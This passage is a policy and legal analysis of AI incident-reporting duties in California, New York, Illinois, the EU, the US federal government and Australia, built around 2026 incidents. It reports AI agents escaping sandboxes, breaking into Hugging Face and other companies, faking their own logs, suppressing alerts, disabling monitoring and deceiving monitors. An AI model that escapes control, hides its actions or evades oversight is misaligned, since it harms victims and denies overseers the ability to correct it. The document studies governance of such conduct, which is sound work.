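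New York's legislators wanted to close that gap. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders negotiated the deadline down to 72 hours and extended the duty to incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They won few other concessions from the governor, and the rest of the law is largely aligned with California's.

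The New York State Legislature gave developers 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" 72 hours from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. A company will normally have grounds for belief before it reaches a determination, so the second period should nearly always end first. But a company that missed that deadline could point to the word "or" and argue that it was entitled to wait until the first period ended. Illinois's version is better because it kept only the reasonable-belief trigger.

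Both states' tests depend on what facts the developer had learned, which is more objective than asking whether anyone at the company had drawn the right conclusion from them.

In all three states, the 24-hour rule covers only incidents that meet one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident and also pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Two of the four definitions require that someone has died or been hurt, and a third requires that a catastrophe has already caused harm, so the rule mainly speeds up warnings of further harm after some has already occurred. If an agent had taken control of hospital equipment but had not yet injured a patient, the rule would not require the developer to warn anyone within a day, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth definition describes. The developer would presumably call the hospital anyway, but a legal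 duty is meant to avoid depending on that.

### "Without undue delay" and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days. This flexibility suits a law that covers everything from a death to an infringement of fundamental rights, but a company cannot easily tell when its report is late, and a regulator may have trouble proving that it was.

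The numbers come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose to sign that year. Signatories promise a first report within these limits:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

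The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the one for reporting a hacked server, perhaps because the deadlines reflect how quickly the damage can spread and how much outside authorities can still do about it.

The two-day and five-day limits come from the Code of Practice, though BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes them as timelines specified in the AI Act. A signatory that reports a cyberattack on the eighth day has broken its commitment under the Code, but the Commission would still have to show that eight days was an undue delay under Article 55. The Code would be good but not conclusive evidence of what the industry considers prompt.

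The Code's reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, which makes the Code's rule closer to New York's than to California's.

### One breach, four sets of deadlines

Suppose that a large developer finds out at nine o'clock on Monday 1 February 2027 that one of its agents has broken into another company's servers. It has signed the EU Code, its model is above every threshold, and it knows enough that morning to be sure what happened. Assume too, generously, that the breach qualifies as a reportable incident everywhere. The developer would then face this calendar:

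| Due by | What the developer must send | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m. | A warning, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable police or safety agency |
| Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | Incident report | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | Incident report | Illinois' emergency management agency and Attorney General |
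| Saturday 6 February | First report of a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code | AI Office |
| Tuesday 16 February | Incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Every four weeks after the first EU report | Update, while the incident is unresolved | AI Office |
| 60 days after resolution | Final report, under the Code | AI Office |

A company with shares on a US stock exchange might have another deadline. Merken and Scarcella note that federal securities rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. That disclosure is public, unlike everything in the table.

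If the developer needed ten days to be sure, the first reports to New York, Illinois and Brussels would probably still be due in the first week, because each of those deadlines can run from a well-founded suspicion. The California report might not be due until 26 February.

None of the reporting duties in the table requires a developer to tell a company that its agent broke into the company's systems. The reports go to public authorities, and the three state laws don't require those authorities to warn the victim. Within three days of finding the incidents, Anthropic voluntarily told the organisations whose systems its models had entered. Breach-notification laws may partly fill this gap when an intrusion exposes personal data. Otherwise, a business in Hugging Face's position learns of an intrusion only if its own security team detects it or the developer chooses to report it.

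The Medicare breach shows how much the differences between the deadlines could matter. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. If the incident had qualified, and if the write-up counts as the moment of discovery, New York's deadline would have expired on 15 August, the Code's on 17 August and California's on 27 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Even the slowest deadline would have required a report two weeks earlier, though to an office outside Australia.

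Sending nearly the same form to four authorities in two American states and Europe, and then another to California, is tedious but probably costs little compared with finding out what happened. The states have also left room for a single federal report. Each lets a developer meet its reporting duty by complying with a federal rule that the state has designated as at least equally strict. New York would still require a copy, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits. The states have no suitable rule to designate yet, since Merken and Scarcella found no federal system that generally requires companies to report dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it.

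### What a report contains

The state reports are short enough that a developer could complete one in a page. California's form requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. New York and Illinois require the same information.

This is about right for a first alert, because few companies will know after 72 hours why an agent did what it did. Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents changed substantially between July and September. But in all three states a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report and doesn't have to, so it can leave a wrong first explanation uncorrected in the state's files. The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would usually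 include an honest early mistake.

The forms also don't cover the victim's identity, the safeguards that failed, the logs or the planned fix. METR wants an independent investigation to answer similar questions. New York could ask for some of this information later without a new statute. Its legislature authorised the new office to consider further reporting requirements by regulation, and gave information gathered after a critical safety incident as an example. California's emergency office has no comparable power to add to the form.

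The EU Code requires more, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and the developer's actual or planned response. Signatories add these details as they learn them. They must also collect some of the evidence in advance. According to act legal, the Commission is concerned that signs of a coming incident are often scattered and short-lived, and that a company may have lost or overwritten them by the time it knows anything is wrong. Signatories must keep incident reports for at least five years and detailed records of their safety work for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If agents fake parts of their own logs, as OpenAI's did, these records may still have permanent gaps.

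### Who may read it

The public cannot obtain incident reports from California, Illinois or New York because each state exempted them from its freedom of information law. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they share a report with other parts of government. Illinois copied that requirement, but New York made it optional, so its office "may" weigh those risks. New York's approach seems more practical for incidents that cross borders or involve several agencies.

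The public gets only an annual summary with the names removed. California's duty to produce one begins on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 1 January 2028. Illinois must produce its first by the start of 2029. Perhaps half a dozen companies are large enough to attract attention, so readers will often be able to guess which developer was involved in a striking incident. Officials may respond by making the summaries vaguer.

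New York's exemption appears to contain a copying error. It protects developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models sent "pursuant to" the Act's section on transparency, but the duty to send those summaries is in the next section, on reporting. The phrase probably came from California's law, which puts the duty in its transparency section. A court would most likely read the exemption as the legislature evidently meant it, but a journalist might still sue for the summaries.

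There are fair reasons to keep the reports confidential. California's legislature restricted access to them because, it said, publishing them could endanger people or hamper officials still dealing with an incident. A report filed in the first days of the Hugging Face attack might have described a software flaw that other attackers could still use. A company is also more likely to write candidly if its competitors and the people suing it cannot request the document. These reasons weaken with time, but none of the state laws provides for releasing a full report once the flaw is fixed.

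### Penalties

In California, New York and Illinois, the fines for failing to report apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to impose them, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly create no right for private parties to sue.

The maximum state fines are small for the companies the laws cover. California's limit of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer first counts as large. By contrast, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million in Europe, which is 100 times the most that New York or Illinois could impose for a repeated violation and 300 times California's limit. The Commission can fine companies for giving incorrect,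 incomplete or misleading answers to its questions as well as for breaking the rules.

An American developer that thinks an incident might be embarrassing could rationally prefer a $1 million penalty to disclosing it. In the states, the lawsuit itself is probably a greater deterrent than the penalty, because it would make public both the incident and the decision to conceal it.

### Publishing frameworks and model reports

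Publication duties follow a different schedule, tied to the release of models. SB 53 requires two kinds of document. The first is a "frontier AI framework", in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year.

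The second is a transparency report, which any frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version contains little more than the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can include all this in the system card that leading companies already publish with a new model, so for those companies the duty partly makes an existing practice mandatory.

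New York's requirements are nearly identical to California's, but it could matter that New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, where California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Illinois went back to "approaches", but requires developers to provide the summaries in their model reports in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can check claims more easily.

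The extra precision in New York matters because all three states can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. This may be the provision that best fits the summer's events. For example, a developer's published framework might commit it to testing agents with no route to the internet. If an agent broke out, it might cause too little harm for the incident to be reportable, but the developer could still have broken the law by not keeping that commitment.

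Companies that can be fined for breaking specific promises have a reason to make vague ones. A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. None of the states requires a regulator to approve the change first, though observers can compare the two versions and object.

A larger gap is that developers must publish model reports only for models they deploy. All three states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and exclude making it available mainly for development or evaluation. OpenAI therefore had no duty to publish a transparency report on the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had none on the unreleased model that scanned some 9,000 targets. Giving such a model to a contractor like Irregular for testing would not count as deployment. Large developers must regularly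 send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but those are confidential, so the public may first learn that a model exists when it causes an incident.

In Europe, more of the material goes to the regulator and less to the public. Before putting a model on the market, signatories to the Code must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report that describes the model and how they have assessed and reduced its systemic risks. They publish only high-level summaries of these reports and of their frameworks, and only when this is needed to reduce risks. They need not publish summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Outside researchers will therefore usually learn more from documents written for California, although EU officials should know considerably more than their Californian counterparts.

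### Redactions, trade secrets and security

A full description of a developer's safeguards would help attackers and could give rivals the results of expensive research. The three states therefore let developers redact published documents where "necessary" to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind it allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

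SB 53 requires redactions to be "necessary", which is a reasonably high standard, but the developer decides whether they meet it. No official routinely reads the unredacted framework to check. The Attorney General could presumably demand the text in a lawsuit, but would need grounds to sue over a passage the office had not read. Illinois will partly solve this problem in 2028, when auditors gain access to the unredacted documents.

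Disclosure conflicts with security and trade secrecy more for some types of information than for others. Details of an unpatched flaw should stay secret until someone fixes it. The instructions a company uses to filter dangerous requests may need to stay secret for longer. But much of what outsiders would like to know is neither a trade secret nor useful to attackers: whether the agent had internet access, how many people were watching it, and how long the company took to notice the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their 2026 incidents that answered some of these questions. This is decent evidence that a developer can disclose a good deal without damaging its security, at least once it has fixed the flaw.

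### The free-speech objection

American developers could also challenge the publication duties as compelled speech, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject than when it requires purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product, such as a warning label.

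Some reporting duties may violate the First Amendment. California required large social media companies to report to the state on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made the companies take public positions on contentious matters.

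A challenger could describe a safety framework in similar terms. Whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is disputed, and SB 53 requires large developers to discuss the question publicly using the legislature's definition of "catastrophic risk". The state could reasonably answer that the law lets developers choose their own thresholds and methods, doesn't require them to conclude that their products are dangerous, and asks mainly for an account of what they have done. Release dates and lists of intended uses are plainly factual, but summaries of risk assessments involve judgement and so are more open to challenge.

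Incident reports should be easier to defend than frameworks. They concern specific events and go to an office that keeps them confidential, so the company is not speaking to the public. California's legislature also made SB 53 severable, so a court could strike down a publication duty and leave the reporting duty in force.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

The EU has begun to use its powers, though press accounts conflate several of the steps. Developers have had a duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

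The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests went out that week, without naming a day. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not identify the companies. The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

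On 9 October, Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of.

On 14 October Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered. Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or a later set aimed at the two incidents.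 Virkkunen spoke about the requests in Dublin the same day, again without naming anyone.

By handing over the documents voluntarily, OpenAI and Anthropic did not concede that Article 55 obliged them to report. They can still argue that the Act's exemption for research and testing covered the agents involved.

The only publicly known legal step is the Commission's request for information to both companies. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission make such a request without first accusing anyone of an infringement. The Commission is not known to have opened formal proceedings against either company. Euronews described it as investigating both, and Constantin repeated this. The description is accurate in the everyday sense, since officials are asking questions about particular events. In late November, Uuk still wrote only that the Commission "questions" the two companies.

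If the answers don't satisfy the Commission, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or, in a serious case, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before imposing a fine, it would have to send the company its preliminary findings and let the company respond. OpenAI or Anthropic would then have strong reason to invoke the research exemption, and the Commission would have to defend in a formal decision a position it has so far set out only in guidance.

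## US demands made without a new statute: executive instructions, pledges and lawsuits

US federal officials had no equivalent to the AI Act power that the European Commission used to question OpenAI and Anthropic. President Donald Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, and his administration relied on a pledge, a task force warning and voluntary guidance. State attorneys general used older consumer protection laws to demand evidence from OpenAI.

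### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

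- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the fixes happen.

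The wording on hacking followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta had reported a testing incident of its own in August. The first layer covers training, where most of the 2026 incidents happened, but the findings go to the company's own board. None of the four layers involves telling a government, a victim or the public about an incident, so OpenAI could have had all four in place and still told Services Australia about the Medicare breach a month late.

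Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies had to police themselves. It created no regulatory requirement, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The companies were already taking some of those steps or had previously promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

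The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on. That is a fair defence of a first agreement among rivals, but terms they can all accept are unlikely to be strict.

The external audit is the layer most likely to produce information a company would prefer not to have. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by hiring either a demanding outsider or the firm that designed its controls. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is still sound.

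The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let them create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. American stockbrokers already answer to such a body, which can fine them or expel them from the business because a federal statute makes most of them join. Without a statute, an AI equivalent could discipline only companies that chose to join, and they could leave.

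### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October. Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

The Force's first case was the visa applications, which Anthropic disclosed to the State Department on 8 October. The next day, the Force said that developers must report incidents with their models at once and repair any damage promptly, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays the statement, which was given exclusively to Axios. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's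 leaders also warned AI companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated".

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force had already told companies to report immediately, but it had not yet decided what they should report, to whom or in what form. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the officials discussed no new laws or rules.

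### What a company risks by refusing

The Force issued a demand, although Aydogan's headline says that the administration "mandates" reporting. The article mentions no statute and notes that the Force specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. A binding federal rule normally needs an act of Congress or an agency regulation issued under one, and a task force's statement to the press is neither.

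The US government has previously had a firmer legal basis for such demands. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on supplying the national defence, to require reports on the training and safety testing of the largest models. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither Aydogan nor Stan reports that the Force has invoked the same Act.

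A company that refused to report an incident would probably not be fined for that alone, but refusing would still be risky. The Commerce Department's order in June led Anthropic to switch off two models the same night, which showed developers how quickly the executive can act when it has a legal power to use. Export controls concern foreign access to technology, so a court might reject their use as a punishment for failing to report, but the company could lose weeks of sales before the court ruled. The government is also a customer and could buy from another supplier.

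Ferguson's position adds another risk, because the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A developer that publicly promises to disclose incidents promptly and then conceals one could face such a suit. A company that does report an incident must be truthful, because knowingly making a materially false statement to federal officials is a crime.

The Force may already have softened its position. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that in mid-November the Force urged federal agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that companies would report critical incidents voluntarily. If this is right, disclosure went from mandatory to voluntary in about five weeks. The evidence is weak, however, because Emergent is a software vendor and its article relies on an unnamed official and gives conflicting dates for the meeting.

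### The practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA

The most precise federal document is openly voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 16 October, and it sets out practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

Under the new definition, Hoefer explains, a "control incident" happens when an agent takes a significant, "uninstructed" action that undermines its operator's safeguards, whether these restrict the task or keep humans in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects no one outside the company. The agencies define a near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share information about both with the three agencies.

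This definition fits the year's events much better than the state laws do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of their sandbox and coordinated with one another, so that attack clearly meets it. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too.

It is less clear whether the word "uninstructed" covers the cases in which Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked real companies that shared a name with the invented target. A developer could argue that the agent followed its instructions and that a human had made the attack possible. A critic could reply that nobody had instructed the models to attack a real business, and that Anthropic's models explained away the warning signs.

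The agencies also exclude cases in which an adversary is the primary cause, for example by hiding instructions in a webpage that the agent reads. They treat a jailbreak by a user as a separate kind of event, although the Force wants to hear about jailbreaks too. These distinctions make the eventual statistics more useful, but a company may not know the cause when it first finds suspicious logs, so it would do better to report the incident before trying to classify it.

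A company that follows the practices will preserve evidence, keep logs that an agent cannot easily tamper with, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. The states' short forms require far less. A plaintiff could cite the practices as evidence of what a careful developer does, but they would be of limited use in a suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because the agencies published them three months after it.

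### Fifteen attorneys general and two subpoenas

Criminal hacking law fits these events badly because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded their authorised access. Fischer and Presta note that when an agent acts on its own, prosecutors have no clear responsible party.

The states therefore turned to laws on consumer protection and data privacy. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI named its models as the source of the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company. They asked it to preserve all records of the incident and said it might have broken state and federal law, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Such a letter doesn't force a company to hand over anything, but a company that destroys records after receiving one will struggle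 to convince a judge that it did so innocently.

Alabama's attorney general went further on 20 August, issuing a subpoena (a formal demand that a court can enforce) for all potentially relevant documents, data and information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September. By then he was investigating "incidents", in the plural, and monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

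### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit claims that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim requires an event that meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

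Bonta's first claim is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it worked. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta's complaint accuses the company of promising safety and security while developing models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

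According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control during tests, but had made only 27 public. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, and no court has tested them. Even so, no reporting duty in force had given the public a comparable figure.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its technical report, the independent reports and the safeguards it has added since July. Anthropic's and Google's models also broke into other companies' systems, which supports OpenAI's point about the underlying behaviour. But this is a weak defence against a claim of deception, which depends on what OpenAI itself told the public.

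The nuisance claim may be harder to prove. States have brought such claims against makers of lead paint and opioids, products that injured large numbers of people. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which is a much smaller harm. Bonta will probably have to persuade the court that the risk of worse attacks already interferes with the public's rights.

The possible penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two defendants (the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted each person misled about safety, the total for a million people would be $5 billion.

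Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and the court to order changes to the company's practices. Such an order could require OpenAI to report regularly to the state, which its competitors do not have to do.

The Unfair Competition Law might also make the White House accord partly enforceable. If a company advertises that an independent auditor checks its safeguards but has never hired one, Bonta could call that a fraudulent practice. Desai's objection applies here too, because it is hard to prove a company broke a promise when nobody has defined "independent".

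### What subpoenas and lawsuits can uncover

A developer writes its own incident report, but an investigator with a subpoena chooses what to ask for and can obtain messages and test records that employees wrote before they knew outsiders would read them. Those records can show when the company first noticed a problem and whether managers rejected a proposed safeguard. Once a lawsuit begins, discovery also lets each side question the other's witnesses under oath.

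| | Reporting duty under SB 53 | Investigative subpoena | Court discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A developer discovers an event that meets the definition | An attorney general suspects a breach of existing law | Someone has filed a lawsuit |
| Who chooses the contents | The legislature, through a short form | The attorney general | Both sides, with a judge settling disputes |
| What it yields | The date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief description | Internal documents, data and written answers | Internal documents and sworn testimony |
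| Who sees it | State officials | Investigators, at least until they sue | Both sides, and the public if it enters the open court record |
| Earliest use over Hugging Face | None, because the incident did not meet the threshold | 20 August | After 16 November |

Subpoenas come later because officials have to suspect something first. Alabama issued its subpoena 40 days after the attack began, and only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had both gone public. Officials can't use a subpoena to warn the next victim while an agent is still active, and no attorney general would have thought to send one about the Medicare breach in July, when OpenAI itself had not yet found it. But an investigation can uncover more than the event that prompted it, as when one that began with a single incident led to the allegation about 80.

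Discovery is even slower, because OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case, dispute individual requests and withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. A settlement could end the case before much of the evidence becomes public. Lawsuits are a poor source of prompt safety information, but they are a good way to check whether a company's earlier account was complete.

### The argument over flexible demands

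Trump opposes restrictions on AI, arguing that the government should never stifle its growth. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, makes a more specific argument for the accord. He says it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes better methods for making models safe. Zuckerberg argues that the accord is only a start, which leaves room for improvement as companies learn what works.

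Speed is the strongest advantage of this approach. The companies signed the accord 80 days after the Hugging Face attack began, and the three agencies published their practices 17 days later. SB 315, which the Illinois House passed before the attack, will not impose duties until 2027. The practices also cover near misses, which the state laws do not, and the agencies can revise a definition that works badly without waiting for a legislature.

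Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubts that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks, Rugaber and colleagues report. GovAI found that the voluntary investigations after the summer's incidents produced concrete lessons but were too narrow to answer some important questions.

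The lack of a defined trigger for disclosure is a practical problem as well as a legal one. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, the complaint counts more than 80, and Dempsey cites one account of tens of thousands across the leading developers. A company told to disclose "incidents" immediately could justify almost any of these totals. The most candid company would then look less safe than rivals that counted narrowly, even if it wasn't.

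Candid incident reports also expose companies to legal risk. Hoefer warns that a report explaining what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's complaint supports this warning, since it draws on OpenAI's own publications and on what the company told investigators. If the Force did advise federal agencies to be lenient with companies that report, that advice does not bind Bonta, the other attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and a task force cannot protect incident reports from use in court, as Congress could.

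## Laws proposed after the incidents in Australia, Britain and the US Congress

Governments and legislators in three countries have since proposed making such demands law. Australia's government has accepted the findings of a review and promised a regulator, the British government has tabled an amendment to a bill already before Parliament, and members of the US Congress have introduced three rival bills. None of these proposals yet imposes a duty on any developer.

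### Australia's review and the promised regulator

Australia is the clearest case of one incident leading to a proposed law. On 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, the government published PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review. Officials were to examine what AI companies should have to report and to whom, how agencies share information during an incident, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter incidents. The review was also to inform Australia's AI Standards, national rules then in preparation.

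Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and said it had accepted them all. It initially withheld the full text, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Several of the recommendations ask the government only to consider a change, so accepting them does not commit it to making one. The recommendation on reporting, for example, asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date.

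Ministers made firmer promises the same day. They plan to legislate "strong mandatory safety and security protections" and set up a dedicated AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose significant penalties on a company that breaches those obligations, refuses independent checks of its models or fails to notify the government "rapidly" of a cybersecurity incident.

| Subject | What the review recommends | What ministers announced |
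|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | "Consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents | Penalties for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly |
| Access to developers | Exchange information and staff with AI companies, and encourage them to work in Australia | Penalties for refusing independent checks of models |
| Criminal law | "Consider options" for reform, including a "failure to prevent" offence | An update of the criminal law |

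The ministers went further than the review on reporting by promising penalties, but they described a narrower set of events. PM&C included misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intended, whether or not the agent breaks into anything. The visa applications and the false police tip would fit that description. A law limited to cybersecurity incidents would probably not cover them, and would repeat the main weakness of the American and European definitions. The government has not yet published a bill, so it still has time to correct this.

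The announcement also goes further than the review on access, where the review relies on secondments and technical exchanges that need a company's consent. A regulator could penalise a company for refusing to have its models checked. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the checks.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. The society has an interest in this because its members would be candidates for those jobs. The request is still reasonable, because few people outside the frontier developers have investigated an agent that broke out of a test.

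Australian officials published their recommendations 47 days after the terms of reference, but the bill is not due until 2027, and Parliament must pass it before the new regulator can penalise anyone. PM&C concluded that the government "expects and should demand" major improvements in incident reporting from AI companies. Until the bill becomes law, the government can only ask for those improvements and cannot fine companies that fail to make them.

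### Protection for companies that report early

The review also recommends that the government explore ways to support timely reporting of AI incidents. One option is to copy the "limited use" rules in Australian cyber law, which restrict what officials may do with information a company gives them.

Parliament created those rules because a hacked business may hesitate to ask the government for help if the information could reach a regulator that might sue it. The business can describe the attack to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who may use the information to help the business and protect others. The coordinator may not give it to a regulator to build a civil case against the business, and the business's opponents generally cannot use it as evidence in court.

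The rules offer less protection than a safe harbour. They protect the information a company hands over, but the company remains liable for what it did. A regulator that obtains the same logs through its own powers can still sue, and the police can still investigate a crime.

Governments can limit how officials use incident reports whether reporting is compulsory or voluntary. Australia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* requires many businesses to report a ransomware payment within 72 hours of making it, and limits how officials can use those reports. A law on AI incidents could likewise set a short reporting deadline and restrict how the reports are used.

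The wording would have to change, though, because the current rules protect the victim of an attack. In the Medicare case the victim was Services Australia, and OpenAI was the source of the breach. Voters may not see why a company that caused an intrusion deserves the same protection as one that suffered it. The best answer is that OpenAI had the only full record of what its agent had done, and the government needed it quickly.

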